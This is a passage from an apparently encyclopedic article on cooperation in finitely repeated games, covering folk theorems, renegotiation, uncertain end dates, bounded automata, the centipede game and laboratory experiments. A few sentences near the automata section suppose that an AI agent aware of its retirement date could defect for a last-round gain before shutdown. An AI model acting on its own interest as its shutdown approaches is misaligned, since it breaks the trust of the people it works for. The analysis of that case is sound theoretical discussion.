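Like Fudenberg and Maskin's result for reputation models, the theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. In a long C, D, E game, the players can average nearly 4 points each, 1.01 each, or 4.2 for A and 3.2 for B. Playing D in every round is still an equilibrium. A known end therefore doesn't rule out cooperation in such games, but the theorem doesn't imply that the players will cooperate.

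The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition on the range of payoffs, but it has only one equilibrium, so neither player can have two different equilibrium payoffs.

A small addition at the end of a repeated game can change this. In their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna treat a repeated game as a long opening followed by an "end-game", which can be a different game. In one of their examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma put money into a joint account, and at the end each names a way to divide it. If they name the same division, they split the money that way, and otherwise they get nothing. Any division can be an equilibrium, since a player who names a different one gets nothing.

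Suppose each player sets aside 4 points. If both have cooperated throughout, they split the 8 points evenly. If one has defected, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 7. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma then gains 2 points but loses 3, so both cooperate to the end. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may work similarly, as a bonus that is tiny compared with lifetime wages but large enough to matter near the end.

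The same idea applies to the reputation models, and it weakens one defense of them. Fudenberg and Maskin had hoped that people could judge between equilibria by asking how believable the irrational player behind each one was. Benoît and Krishna show that a single type of player can support all of them. This player might not care about the outcome near the end of the game, and is therefore willing to carry out any punishment then. Benoît and Krishna think "senility" describes this better than "irrationality", since the indifference sets in only near the end.

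### Smith's condition and the 1987 result

Benoit and Krishna suspected that cooperation might be possible even if only one player's payoff differed between equilibria. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out when this is true. His condition is that, working back from the end of the game, each player in turn can be given an incentive to follow the agreed plan.

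In Smith's example, a single round of a three-player game has several equilibria. Players 1 and 2 get 2 points in all of them, but player 3 gets 2 in some and 3 in others. The players can therefore use the closing rounds to reward or punish only player 3. This lets them induce player 3 to take an action that lowers its own immediate payoff shortly before the end. While player 3 is taking that action, the other two face a different game, whose only equilibrium gives player 2 just 1 point. Player 2's payoff now depends on what player 3 does, so the players can reward or punish player 2 as well. Once they can influence both player 2 and player 3 in this way, they can also reward or punish player 1.

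The action reduces player 3's payoff by 4 points, and each closing round can make up 1 of them, so player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only in games of at least 5 rounds. Player 1 has more than one only in games of at least 19 rounds.

Smith calls this property recursively distinct Nash payoffs. A game has it exactly when, for some number of rounds, every player has at least two possible payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the process stops before it reaches everyone, the remaining players average their one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma the process can't start, because each player has only one equilibrium payoff.

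Smith's proof contained a mistake that went uncorrected for more than twenty years. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, gave a counterexample to the proof in which two of three players always have the same payoffs. Smith's strategies are supposed to give each player an average of 1.5 points, but one of these two players can get close to 1.6 by repeatedly provoking its own punishment. The theorem is still true, because Demeze-Jouatsa also gave a new proof.

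All these results require credible threats. Benoit and Krishna (1987), in *Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games*, dropped that requirement and needed much weaker conditions. As they explain in their 1998 paper, one equilibrium in the closing rounds is enough if it gives every player sufficiently more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The players don't need a second equilibrium because they can threaten a punishment that they would not want to carry out.

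In a game from Ray's notes on repeated games, two firms choose low, medium or high output. They earn 10 each if both choose low and 7 each if both choose medium, and a firm that chooses medium against low earns 15. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose medium, but a firm can keep its rival from earning more than 0 by choosing high.

Suppose the firms play twice and plan to choose low output, then medium. Each threatens to choose high in round 2 if the other cheats in round 1. A firm that complies earns 10 + 7 = 17, and a cheater earns 15 + 0 = 15, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because the punisher would do better by not carrying out the threat. If the cheater responds to high output by choosing low, the punisher earns 7 by choosing high but would earn 15 by choosing medium.

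Even empty threats don't help sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The worst a player can do to an opponent is defect, and the opponent can still get 1 point by defecting too, the same score as in equilibrium.

Later papers covered the remaining cases. González-Díaz's *Finitely repeated games* (2006) characterized all the average payoffs that Nash equilibria of long finite games can approach. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020) did the same for subgame-perfect equilibria in which players do not randomize.

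### Agreeing to skip the punishment

A threat can pass the subgame-perfection test and still be hard to believe. Suppose A defects in round 1 of the two-round C, D, E game. The plan now calls for both to play D and get 1 point each. But if the players can talk before round 2, A can point out that round 1 is over and that both would get 3 by playing E. Although B has been cheated, B gains 2 points by agreeing. If A expects B to agree, A expects 5 + 3 = 8 points from defecting and only 7 from cooperating, so cooperation in round 1 fails.

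Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, presents this as a paradox. The players choose the cooperative plan because it is best for both of them, but applying the same standard again after someone cheats destroys the plan. Both would be better off if they could talk before the game but not during it.

Ray again works backward from the last round, where players who can renegotiate will always choose an equilibrium that they couldn't both improve on. In the C, D, E game that can only be E,E. Since they will play E in the last round whatever happens, that round can't support cooperation in the round before, and the best they can do there is also E,E. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so over 100 rounds each player gets 300 points instead of 399. Cooperation on C unravels as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players fall back on an equilibrium worth 3 points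 a round instead of 1.

The outcome changes if the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Suppose A and B are firms that can also divide a market of two towns. A firm that has the larger town to itself earns 4 points, and a firm that has the smaller one to itself earns 1. If both choose the same town, or if only one tries to divide the market, neither earns anything. Adding these choices to the C, D, E game creates two more equilibria, one that favors A and one that favors B.

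If A cheats in round 1, the firms can now give B the larger town in the last round. A gets 5 + 1 = 6 points in total, still less than the 7 from complying. B gets 4 in the last round, more than the 3 from E,E, so B has no reason to forgive A. The joint account works the same way, because the player who was cheated gets 7 of the 8 points and would get fewer from an even split.

Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the game gets longer, the set of average payoffs that survive renegotiation shrinks either to a single point or to a connected stretch of the efficient frontier. On that frontier, no player can gain without another losing. Renegotiation therefore doesn't always destroy cooperation. If a range of payoffs survives, all of them are efficient, which rules out the wasteful equilibria that the 1985 theorem allowed.

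Cooperation can also start and stop during a game. In one of Ray's examples, a lender makes a series of loans and chooses whether the borrower invests each in a good or a bad project. The lender earns the same interest either way, so the threat to insist on the bad project survives renegotiation. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, default carries a fixed penalty of 110, and the good project returns 22 percentage points more than the bad one. In the last round, the penalty alone supports a loan of 100. In the round before, adding the threat of a bad project in the last round raises the loan to 120. One round earlier, the threat of bad projects in both later rounds raises it to 144.

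But suppose the bad project can absorb only 130. With three rounds left, the lender would earn less interest by insisting on the bad project, so both sides prefer the good one and the threat disappears. The largest safe loan with four rounds left is therefore 100 again. Counted back from the last round, the loans repeat the sequence 100, 120, 144.

How much renegotiation matters depends on whether the players can talk and whether they trust what they hear. If they can't talk, and each expects the other to play D after a defection, D is each player's best reply and the punishment takes place. In the C, D, E game, a player who switches to E alone gets nothing.

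*Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?* (2013) describes an experiment that compared ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas with versions that had a second equilibrium, in both short and long games. Cooperation rose when the added equilibrium was strict, as in E,E, meaning that a player who was the only one to deviate would lose something. It did not rise when the equilibrium was weak, meaning that such a player would lose nothing. An earlier version, *Voluntary Cooperation Based on Equilibrium Retribution* (2009), calls this difference surprising because in theory either kind of equilibrium can support cooperation in every round but the last.

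## Unknown end dates, limited calculation and common knowledge, 1980–1999

Players can't use the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a reward, but they may still cooperate if they don't know which round is last, as John Nash suggested in his reply to Flood and Dresher. Only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect, but surprisingly small amounts of those kinds are enough.

### A random end

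Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *q*, called the continuation probability, no matter how many rounds have been played. With *q* = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, but a player who has reached round 10, or round 50, still expects nine more.

Against a trigger strategy, a player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *q* + *q*² + *q*³ and so on, which adds up to *q*/(1 − *q*). If this number is at least 1, defecting doesn't pay. In terms of totals, constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *q*) points on average, and defecting at once is worth 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). The first is at least as large as the second when

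*q* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is how far the defector's payoff falls once both players defect. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players have switched to it, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

At the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium even though the game lasts only two rounds on average, but not in a game of exactly 100 rounds. Constant defection remains an equilibrium whatever *q* is, so a random end doesn't guarantee cooperation.

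The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that *q* can also measure patience. A player who values the next round's points at 90% of this round's and expects another round with probability 0.6 should act as if *q* were 0.54.

The formula assumes that *q* never changes. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of another round keeps falling toward 1/2 without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator earns *x*. If *x* is 4, defecting gains 2 points and loses 2 in each later round, as with the standard payoffs. The threshold is then 1/2, and the players can cooperate if the chance of another round falls slowly enough. If *x* is 5, the threshold is 3/5. The chance of another round eventually falls below 3/5 and stays there, so cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round,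 even if another round is almost certain early on. Neither version has a last round, so having no last round isn't enough to sustain cooperation.

### Latest and earliest dates

Uncertainty about the end doesn't sustain cooperation if everyone knows the latest possible round. If a game may stop at any time but can't go past round 100, players who reach round 100 know it is the last, and both defect. In round 99, they don't know whether another round will follow, but they know that both would defect in it, so cooperating now can't secure cooperation later. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it.

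Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments*, used a game of this kind. It lasted between 7 and 17 rounds, and the players knew both limits. Lengths of 11, 12 and 13 rounds had a 4% chance each, and every other length had an 11% chance. After each of the first 16 rounds, the chance of another round was therefore at least 1/2. With the standard payoffs, that would meet the threshold in every round but the last. Backward induction still leads to defection throughout. The threshold calculation assumes that the players will cooperate in the next round if there is one, and in round 17 they won't.

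The philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to make this point about latest dates, in 1983. It applies to an oddly wide range of cases, because almost any relationship has some upper limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shopkeeper called Jones can't make more than one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so he and his customer Smith can be sure they will do business fewer than a trillion times. Yet it would be absurd for them to start cheating each other today for that reason.

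The example shows how much the standard model assumes. If Smith and Jones know the chance of another sale at every point in the future, they must know exactly when that chance first becomes zero, which no real shopkeeper knows. They would also need nearly a trillion layers of belief about each other, one for almost every possible sale.

Becker and Cudd pointed out that the induction doesn't need an upper limit on the number of rounds. It can start at any point after which further play is too unlikely to outweigh an immediate gain, provided that the players can work out where that point is and trust each other to have done so.

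Players who can make small adjustments, such as firms setting their output, can sometimes avoid this. Benoît and Krishna describe work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which the chance of another round falls toward zero but never reaches it. If the players can only cooperate or defect, they always defect. But two firms can each hold back a little output, and hold back less as another round becomes less likely. The gain from cheating on a small concession is much smaller than the benefit of receiving one, so even a slim chance of another round can deter cheating. The chance mustn't fall too fast, but halving it every round is slow enough.

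Knowing the earliest date a game can end does not undermine cooperation in this way. Suppose a game is certain to last 50 rounds and, from then on, has probability *q* of continuing after each round. A player who defects in round 40 faces ten certain rounds of punishment plus an expected *q*/(1 − *q*) more, so the guarantee makes cooperation safer. From round 50 on, the usual threshold applies, and the players can cooperate for as long as the game lasts if *q* is at least 1/2. A promise to keep an AI model running until at least June sets an earliest date, unlike a notice that it will stop by June, which sets a latest date.

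### Almost knowing the length

Cooperation can survive even if both players know a latest possible round, as long as that round isn't common knowledge. *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) has a simple example. One player privately receives the true length of the game and the other privately receives a number five less, and neither knows which they received.

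Suppose the game will last 100 rounds, A's number is 100 and B's is 95. A knows the game will end in round 100 or 105, and B knows it will end in round 95 or 100, so both are sure it won't go past round 105. But A thinks B's number may be 105, in which case B would think the game might last 110 rounds and A's number might be 110. A player with that number would allow for 115 rounds. If the possible lengths have no known maximum, this continues without end, and the backward argument has no agreed last round to start from.

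With the standard payoffs, the players can then cooperate almost to the end. Each follows the trigger strategy, except that a player who sees the game continue past their own number learns exactly when it will end and plans to defect in the last round. Here B learns after round 95 that the game will end in round 100, so B cooperates through round 99 and then defects. A cooperates in all 100 rounds, because round 105 is still possible.

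A is most tempted to defect in round 99. If the game ends in round 100, A gets 5 + 1 = 6 points in the last two rounds by defecting in both, and only 3 + 0 = 3 by sticking to the plan. If it ends in round 105, A gets 11 points over the last seven rounds by defecting from round 99 on, and 23 by sticking to the plan. A therefore sticks to the plan if A thinks the longer game has at least a one-in-five chance. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

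Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that a far smaller departure from common knowledge is enough for cooperation. The players always know the number of rounds, *N*, to within a few rounds. With probability close to 1, they know it exactly, know that they both know it, and so on through a number of layers equal to a small fraction of *N*. The typical deviation of *N* from its average is exponentially small. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, requires only that the players might be wrong about *N* by a single round. In a long game, equilibria can still come close to full cooperation, or to any other average payoffs that the folk theorems allow.

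This is possible because the backward argument depends on layers of belief. Defection in the first round of a 100-round game requires 99 of them. If the players have only ten, the argument covers only roughly the last ten rounds.

In a simplified version with the standard payoffs, a level 0 player, like A in the last example, doesn't know when the game will end. It cooperates until the other player defects, because more rounds may follow. A level 1 player knows which round is last but thinks the other may be at level 0, so it defects only in the last round, as B did. A level 2 player also knows that the other knows which round is last, but thinks the other may be at level 1. It defects in the last two rounds, to defect one round before a level 1 player would. Each further level adds one more round of defection.

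In a 100-round game, a level 10 player plans to defect from round 91 on. It knows that the other player is at level 9 or level 11, and it could try to get ahead of both by defecting in round 89. These are its points over the three rounds from 89 to 91:

| | Other is at level 9 | Other is at level 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect from round 89** | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| **Defect from round 91** | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 |

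Waiting is better if there is at least a 3/7 chance that the other player is at level 9. The benefit of waiting is the chance to find a slightly less informed player still cooperating.

Each level can therefore be up to a third more likely than the one below it. In a 1,000-round game with 100 levels, the chance of meeting a level 0 player can be less than one in a trillion. The players still cooperate for about 900 rounds, and all that cooperation depends on the remote possibility that somebody doesn't know when the game will end.

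However, only some kinds of doubt about the game's length make cooperation possible. If everyone knew that the game couldn't go past round 1,010, a player who reached that round would defect, and cooperation would unravel backward from there. Neyman's theorem shows that a tiny gap in common knowledge can be enough for cooperation, but not that the gaps between real players are of the kind it requires.

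### Players who settle for almost the best

Nash had also noticed that the players at RAND could gain little by abandoning a cooperative plan. In 1980 Roy Radner developed a theory based on such small gains. In what he called an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can raise its average payoff by more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its strategy.

If two players use trigger strategies for 100 rounds, either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, an average of 0.02 points a round. If neither player cares about a difference of 0.02, they can cooperate to the end. In a 1,000-round game, they need to ignore a difference of only 0.002.

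Radner applied the idea to a few firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, he found that if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every near-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

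Benoît and Krishna object that small average gains can add up to a large total. A player who ignores gains of up to 0.02 points a round ignores up to 200 points over 10,000 rounds. Limiting the total instead, so that players ignore any gain of up to 2 points however long the game is, lets them ignore a large share of the points left near the end. In the last round, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 of the 5 points still available.

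The result therefore depends on when the players average. If they judge the plan once, before the first round, the final temptation of 2 points is negligible. If they judge it again as they go, those 2 points average 0.2 a round with ten rounds left and 2 in the last round. A player who will forgo only 0.02 a round would have stopped cooperating by then, and the backward argument could start again.

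### Machines that can't count to the end

Neyman's first answer to the puzzle, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), kept the players fully selfish and fully informed but limited how complicated their strategies could be. He proved that even very generous limits can make cooperation an equilibrium.

The players in this model are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its present state and the other player's move. A machine that always defects needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, as does the trigger strategy, which has one for cooperating and one for punishing.

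A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in round 100 needs 100 states, because it has to count the rounds. While its partner keeps cooperating, it receives the same signal every round, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same moves. A machine with 50 states that hasn't defected by round 50 will therefore never be the first to defect.

Suppose both players in a 100-round game are limited to machines with 50 states. Against a trigger strategy, a machine that defects in round 50 gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the next 50 rounds. Defecting only in round 100 would be profitable, but a machine with 50 states can't count that far. Two trigger strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and both machines cooperate to the end.

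The 1985 theorem also covers machines with more than enough states to count to *N*. Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives its exact form. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*^*k* states, some equilibrium comes within 1/*k* of the cooperative payoff. With *k* = 3, a game of 1,000 rounds would allow machines with between 10 and a billion states, if 1,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

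Machines this large can still cooperate if the equilibrium makes them use their states for something other than counting rounds. For example, each may have to remember a long, random-looking series of moves and respond correctly to it later. This leaves a machine too few states to count with, and if it uses the states for counting anyway, it responds incorrectly and is punished.

If the limit on the machines' size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as without any limit, and both players always defect. Machines of that size are a more reasonable stand-in for unlimited strategy than they sound, since the full list of strategies is much longer still. Neyman estimated that just writing down the number of strategies for a 100-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

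Neyman also mentions automata whose moves can depend on the round number as well as on their internal state. Such a machine needs only two states to play a trigger strategy and defect in round 100. An AI agent that can read a calendar and look up a retirement date has the same advantage. It doesn't have to keep count in memory, so it has little reason to miscount.

A capable agent can easily find the 2-point gain in the last round, but whether it takes that gain depends on what its training has led it to pursue and how it weighs a small gain against a long record.

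A lack of common knowledge is the hardest limit for an agent to overcome by reasoning. However well A reasons, it can't deduce whether B has read a particular notice, or whether B thinks A has read it. Better information can reduce this uncertainty, and a prominent public announcement probably reduces it a good deal. But Neyman showed in 1999 that cooperation can still be possible with many layers of shared knowledge.

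### Does rationality imply backward induction?

All these results accept the backward argument as valid and change one of its assumptions. In the late 1980s, several theorists asked whether rational players have to follow the argument at all. Much of their debate concerned a game from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The game is now called the centipede game because a long version looks like a row of legs when drawn.

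Ann and Bob take turns, and whoever's turn it is can either stop the game or pass. A four-move version, with payoffs from Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, looks like this:

| How the game ends | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 4 | 3 |
| **Bob stops at move 4** | 3 | 6 |
| **Nobody stops** | 6 | 5 |

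At move 4 Bob prefers 6 points to 5, so he stops. Ann foresees this at move 3 and stops to get 4 instead of 3. Bob foresees that at move 2 and stops to get 4 instead of 3, so Ann stops at move 1. Ann finishes with 2 points and Bob with 1, although both would have done better if the game had ended at move 3 or later.

In Rosenthal's own, longer example, the players allow for each other's mistakes, and each is less likely to make a mistake when they would lose more by it. The player at the last move passes by mistake with probability 10%. Because of this, the player just before loses less by passing and does so with probability 22%. At the move before that, the probability is about 36%, and it reaches 100% before the calculation gets back to the first move.

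Later critics questioned the backward induction argument even for players who don't make mistakes. According to Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, the most notable were Reny, Binmore, Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden, who argued that its assumptions are implausible or even incoherent.

Their argument starts from what Bob should think if Ann passes at move 1. In theory, Ann stops there because Bob would stop at move 2, and Bob would stop because he expects a rational Ann to stop at move 3. But a rational Ann would never have passed at move 1, so if she does, Bob may conclude that she isn't rational, or that she doubts whether he is. Stopping now gives him 4 points, while passing gives him 6 if Ann passes again and 3 if she stops. He therefore does better by passing if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will pass again.

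Ann can work this out beforehand. She gets 2 points by stopping at move 1. If she passes, she gets 1 if Bob stops and at least 4 if he passes and she then stops. Passing is worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of confusing him into passing too. Her pass may then be sensible even though it looks irrational, so Bob can no longer treat it as proof that she is irrational. He needs more than the assumption that both are rational to decide what to believe after a move which that assumption ruled out.

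Robert Aumann defended the link between rationality and backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), proving that if common knowledge of rationality holds in a game of perfect information, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. In such a game, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has perfect information if the players take turns, but not in its ordinary form, where they move simultaneously.

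The theorem requires each player to be rational at each of its possible moves, including those it knows the game will never reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality. The players must have common knowledge of it at the start. "Knowledge" here means absolute certainty, which is stronger than a belief held with probability 1, because a surprise can force a player to revise such a belief.

Critics objected mainly to the assumption about moves that nobody reaches. Aumann's 1998 paper shows that the argument doesn't need this assumption in the centipede game, where it is enough for the players to have common knowledge, at the start, that they will choose rationally at the moves they reach.

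The proof is about the last move that play could reach under this assumption. If it were move 3, Bob would know at move 2 that, if he passed, Ann would stop and leave him with 3 points. He could get 4 by stopping, so a rational Bob wouldn't pass, and play couldn't reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out move 2 and every move after move 3 as the last one reached, which leaves only move 1. The proof doesn't depend on what a rational player would do after an irrational move. Aumann notes that the weaker assumption isn't enough in every game of perfect information.

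The mathematics of the 1995 theorem isn't in doubt. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proved it in Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step. The disagreement is about what the theorem's assumptions mean and when anyone could satisfy them. Binmore maintained that rational players wouldn't necessarily continue with backward induction after someone had departed from it, and thought that most theorists had come to agree. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), he accepted that Aumann's conclusion can be justified under a suitable interpretation of "knowledge".

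Aumann's side shows that players with this common knowledge can't pass at move 1. The critics show that a player can be rational without it, and that ordinary rationality doesn't determine how Bob should respond to a surprise. Both can be right, because the theorem excludes the surprise the critics ask about. Aumann had pointed out in 1992 that a small lack of common knowledge of rationality could lead to a very different outcome.

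*Backward-Induction Arguments* offers a way to restore the paradox for ideal players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This requires assuming that they are rational and well informed, and would remain so after any earlier moves, including a long run of cooperation. Such players would defect from the start. The paper stresses that this has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players, who may have good reason to change their minds about each other as they play.

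## Experiments with people, 1986 to the present

Flood and Dresher watched one pair of men play one long game, so nobody could tell whether practice would have changed how they played. Later experimenters had each person play many short games against changing opponents. If people learn backward induction from experience, defection should start earlier in each new game.

### Learning to cooperate, then to defect

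Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. They told the students that every game brought a new opponent, although each student faced the same five people in rotation. Each player earned 60 pfennigs for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator got 145, and the cooperator lost 50. Rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 3 points and mutual defection 1, as in the standard payoffs, the last two amounts become 6.4 and −1.4, so the temptation to defect was stronger than with the standard payoffs.

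At first the students mostly failed to cooperate. Selten and Stoecker counted the pairs in which both students cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, after the first defection, both defected until the end. No more than 6 of the 18 pairs played this way in any of the first seven games. Sixteen pairs did in game 13, and all 18 did in games 23 and 24.

Once the students had learned this pattern, they began to defect earlier. The average round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting students who never intended to defect as round 11. The average fell in all six of the separate groups in which the students played, but by the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. These figures are partly estimates, because when a student's opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the student's intention from written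 comments, stated expectations and earlier play.

Selten and Stoecker explained the shift toward earlier defection with a simple learning rule. A student whose opponent defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A student who defected first may plan to wait a round longer, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Only 21 of 585 observed reactions went in a direction the rule excludes. The rule doesn't imply that cooperation must disappear, and they left open whether the shift would continue to the first round or stop before it.

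They also used the slow start as evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. In that model, players cooperate until near the end from their first game, but the students needed about a dozen games to learn to do so.

### Testing the reputation model

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model more directly by changing what people believed about their opponents. Each participant made 200 choices. One group played 20 ten-round games, with a new partner for each game. A second group changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Two more groups played ten-round games knowing their opponent might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. The probability of this was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

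*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) summarizes the results. People cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was 50%, and least when they changed partners every round. A 0.1% chance made no significant difference compared with having only human partners. By the end of the session, more than 60% of people in each of the three groups that played ten-round games cooperated in round 1, and more than half did for at least six rounds, but fewer than 10% did in round 10.

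This fits the reputation model's main prediction, that people cooperate more when they think their partner is more likely to play tit-for-tat. But the group that changed partners every round also kept cooperating to some extent, even after 200 single rounds, which reputation can't explain. Andreoni and Miller attributed this to "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring with them. Chakraborty (2023) later estimated that between 6% and 20% of players in finitely repeated games are altruistic, and found little sign that people cooperate out of duty.

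Another experiment, by Cox and colleagues in 2015, fits the reputation model less well. Players in each pair moved in turn, and the first mover could sometimes see how the second had behaved in an earlier repeated game. People cooperated more when the first mover had this information, although under the model it should have reduced cooperation by removing the uncertainty that reputations depend on. Cox and colleagues suggested that people decide in advance how long to play tit-for-tat, based on a rough guess about the opponent, without considering how the opponent is reasoning about them.

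Andreoni and Miller's results also seemed to contradict Selten and Stoecker's, which suggested that people learn to defect earlier. In Andreoni and Miller's group with only human partners, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the twentieth.

### Known and random ends

Neither experiment could show how much the known end itself mattered, because a game with a random end may also differ in length. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) separated the two. He had 390 UCLA undergraduates play either games of exactly one, two or four rounds, or games that continued on the roll of a four-sided die and lasted one, two or four rounds on average. Half the sessions used each of two sets of payoffs. On the standard scale, defecting on a cooperator paid 5.3 points in one set and 4.7 in the other. These are the percentages who cooperated,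 leaving out the first three games of each kind, when people were still learning:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactly one round** | 10 | | | |
| **Exactly two rounds** | 13 | 7 | | |
| **Random end, two rounds on average** | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| **Random end, four rounds on average** | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

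In the last round of the four-round game, people cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. They also cooperated less in round 1 than people whose game ended at random, although both games had the same expected length. They seem to have partly anticipated that cooperation would break down later.

People also cooperated more when the payoffs made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. With a 1/2 chance of another round, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under one set of payoffs, which required a chance of at least 0.45, but not under the other, which required at least 0.54. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under the first set and 3% under the second.

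Normann and Wallace, in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, compared a known end, an end the players knew nothing about, and random ends with a high or low chance of another round. In an early version, *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004), they found no significant difference in cooperation rates. Both they and Dal Bó found more cooperation in longer games. Their disagreement about known ends may be partly due to measurement. If a known end mainly affects the last few rounds, it will have little effect on the average over a long game, but a large effect on the average over a game of four rounds.

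People try to defect just before the end of a game even when the end is random. In Dal Bó's games with a 3/4 chance of another round, cooperation fell from 46% in round 1 to 25% in round 7, then recovered slightly. He attributed this partly to people punishing earlier defections and later ending the punishment. That explanation can't account for the results in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), whose subjects played against a computer they knew was using a trigger strategy. Subjects earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated. The threshold for the chance of another round was therefore 1/2, as with the standard payoffs. Above it, the best plan was to cooperate for the whole game, and below it to defect throughout.

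In the main experiment, 10% of students cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.1, and 76% did when it was 0.7. But only 1% to 3% of people in the three samples followed the best plan perfectly in every game. Many began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing".

When the chance of another round is always 0.7, end-timing is a mistake in any round. It gains a player 45 extra points immediately but loses 45 in each later round. On average 2.3 more rounds follow, so the expected net loss is 60 points. People playing against a computer did it more often as they gained experience. They had no reason to fear that the computer would defect first, so end-timing probably also explains some of the decline in cooperation in games between people.

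### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Embrey and colleagues tried to explain why people learned to defect earlier in some studies and later in others. They collected the original data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects in all, and analyzed all of it in the same way. They then ran their own experiment with 212 undergraduates at New York University, most of whom played 30 games.

They found that people in every experiment gradually adopted what they call threshold strategies. Someone with such a strategy cooperates until a chosen round *k* or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting from the start is the special case in which *k* is 1. In the earlier experiments with games of eight or ten rounds, fewer than half of people's first games fit a threshold strategy. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in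 all but one version.

As people make fewer mistakes, they can appear to be learning to cooperate for longer. Suppose someone plans to defect from round 5 but often defects sooner by mistake in early games. As she makes fewer mistakes, her first defection comes later on average, even though her plan hasn't changed. Meanwhile, people with threshold strategies have a reason to defect earlier, because the best reply to someone who defects from round *k* is to defect from round *k* − 1. Both kinds of learning affect the average round of first defection.

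Among pairs who cooperated in round 1, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. In the version of the new experiment with the most cooperation, the round in which cooperation between these pairs most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Average cooperation in this version rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experimenter who stopped after eight games would have concluded that people learn to cooperate.

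Andreoni and Miller's data show a similar pattern when separated by round. Cooperation in the last round fell quickly, while cooperation in earlier rounds rose at first, then fell once people had stopped cooperating in the following round.

### Payoffs, length and speed

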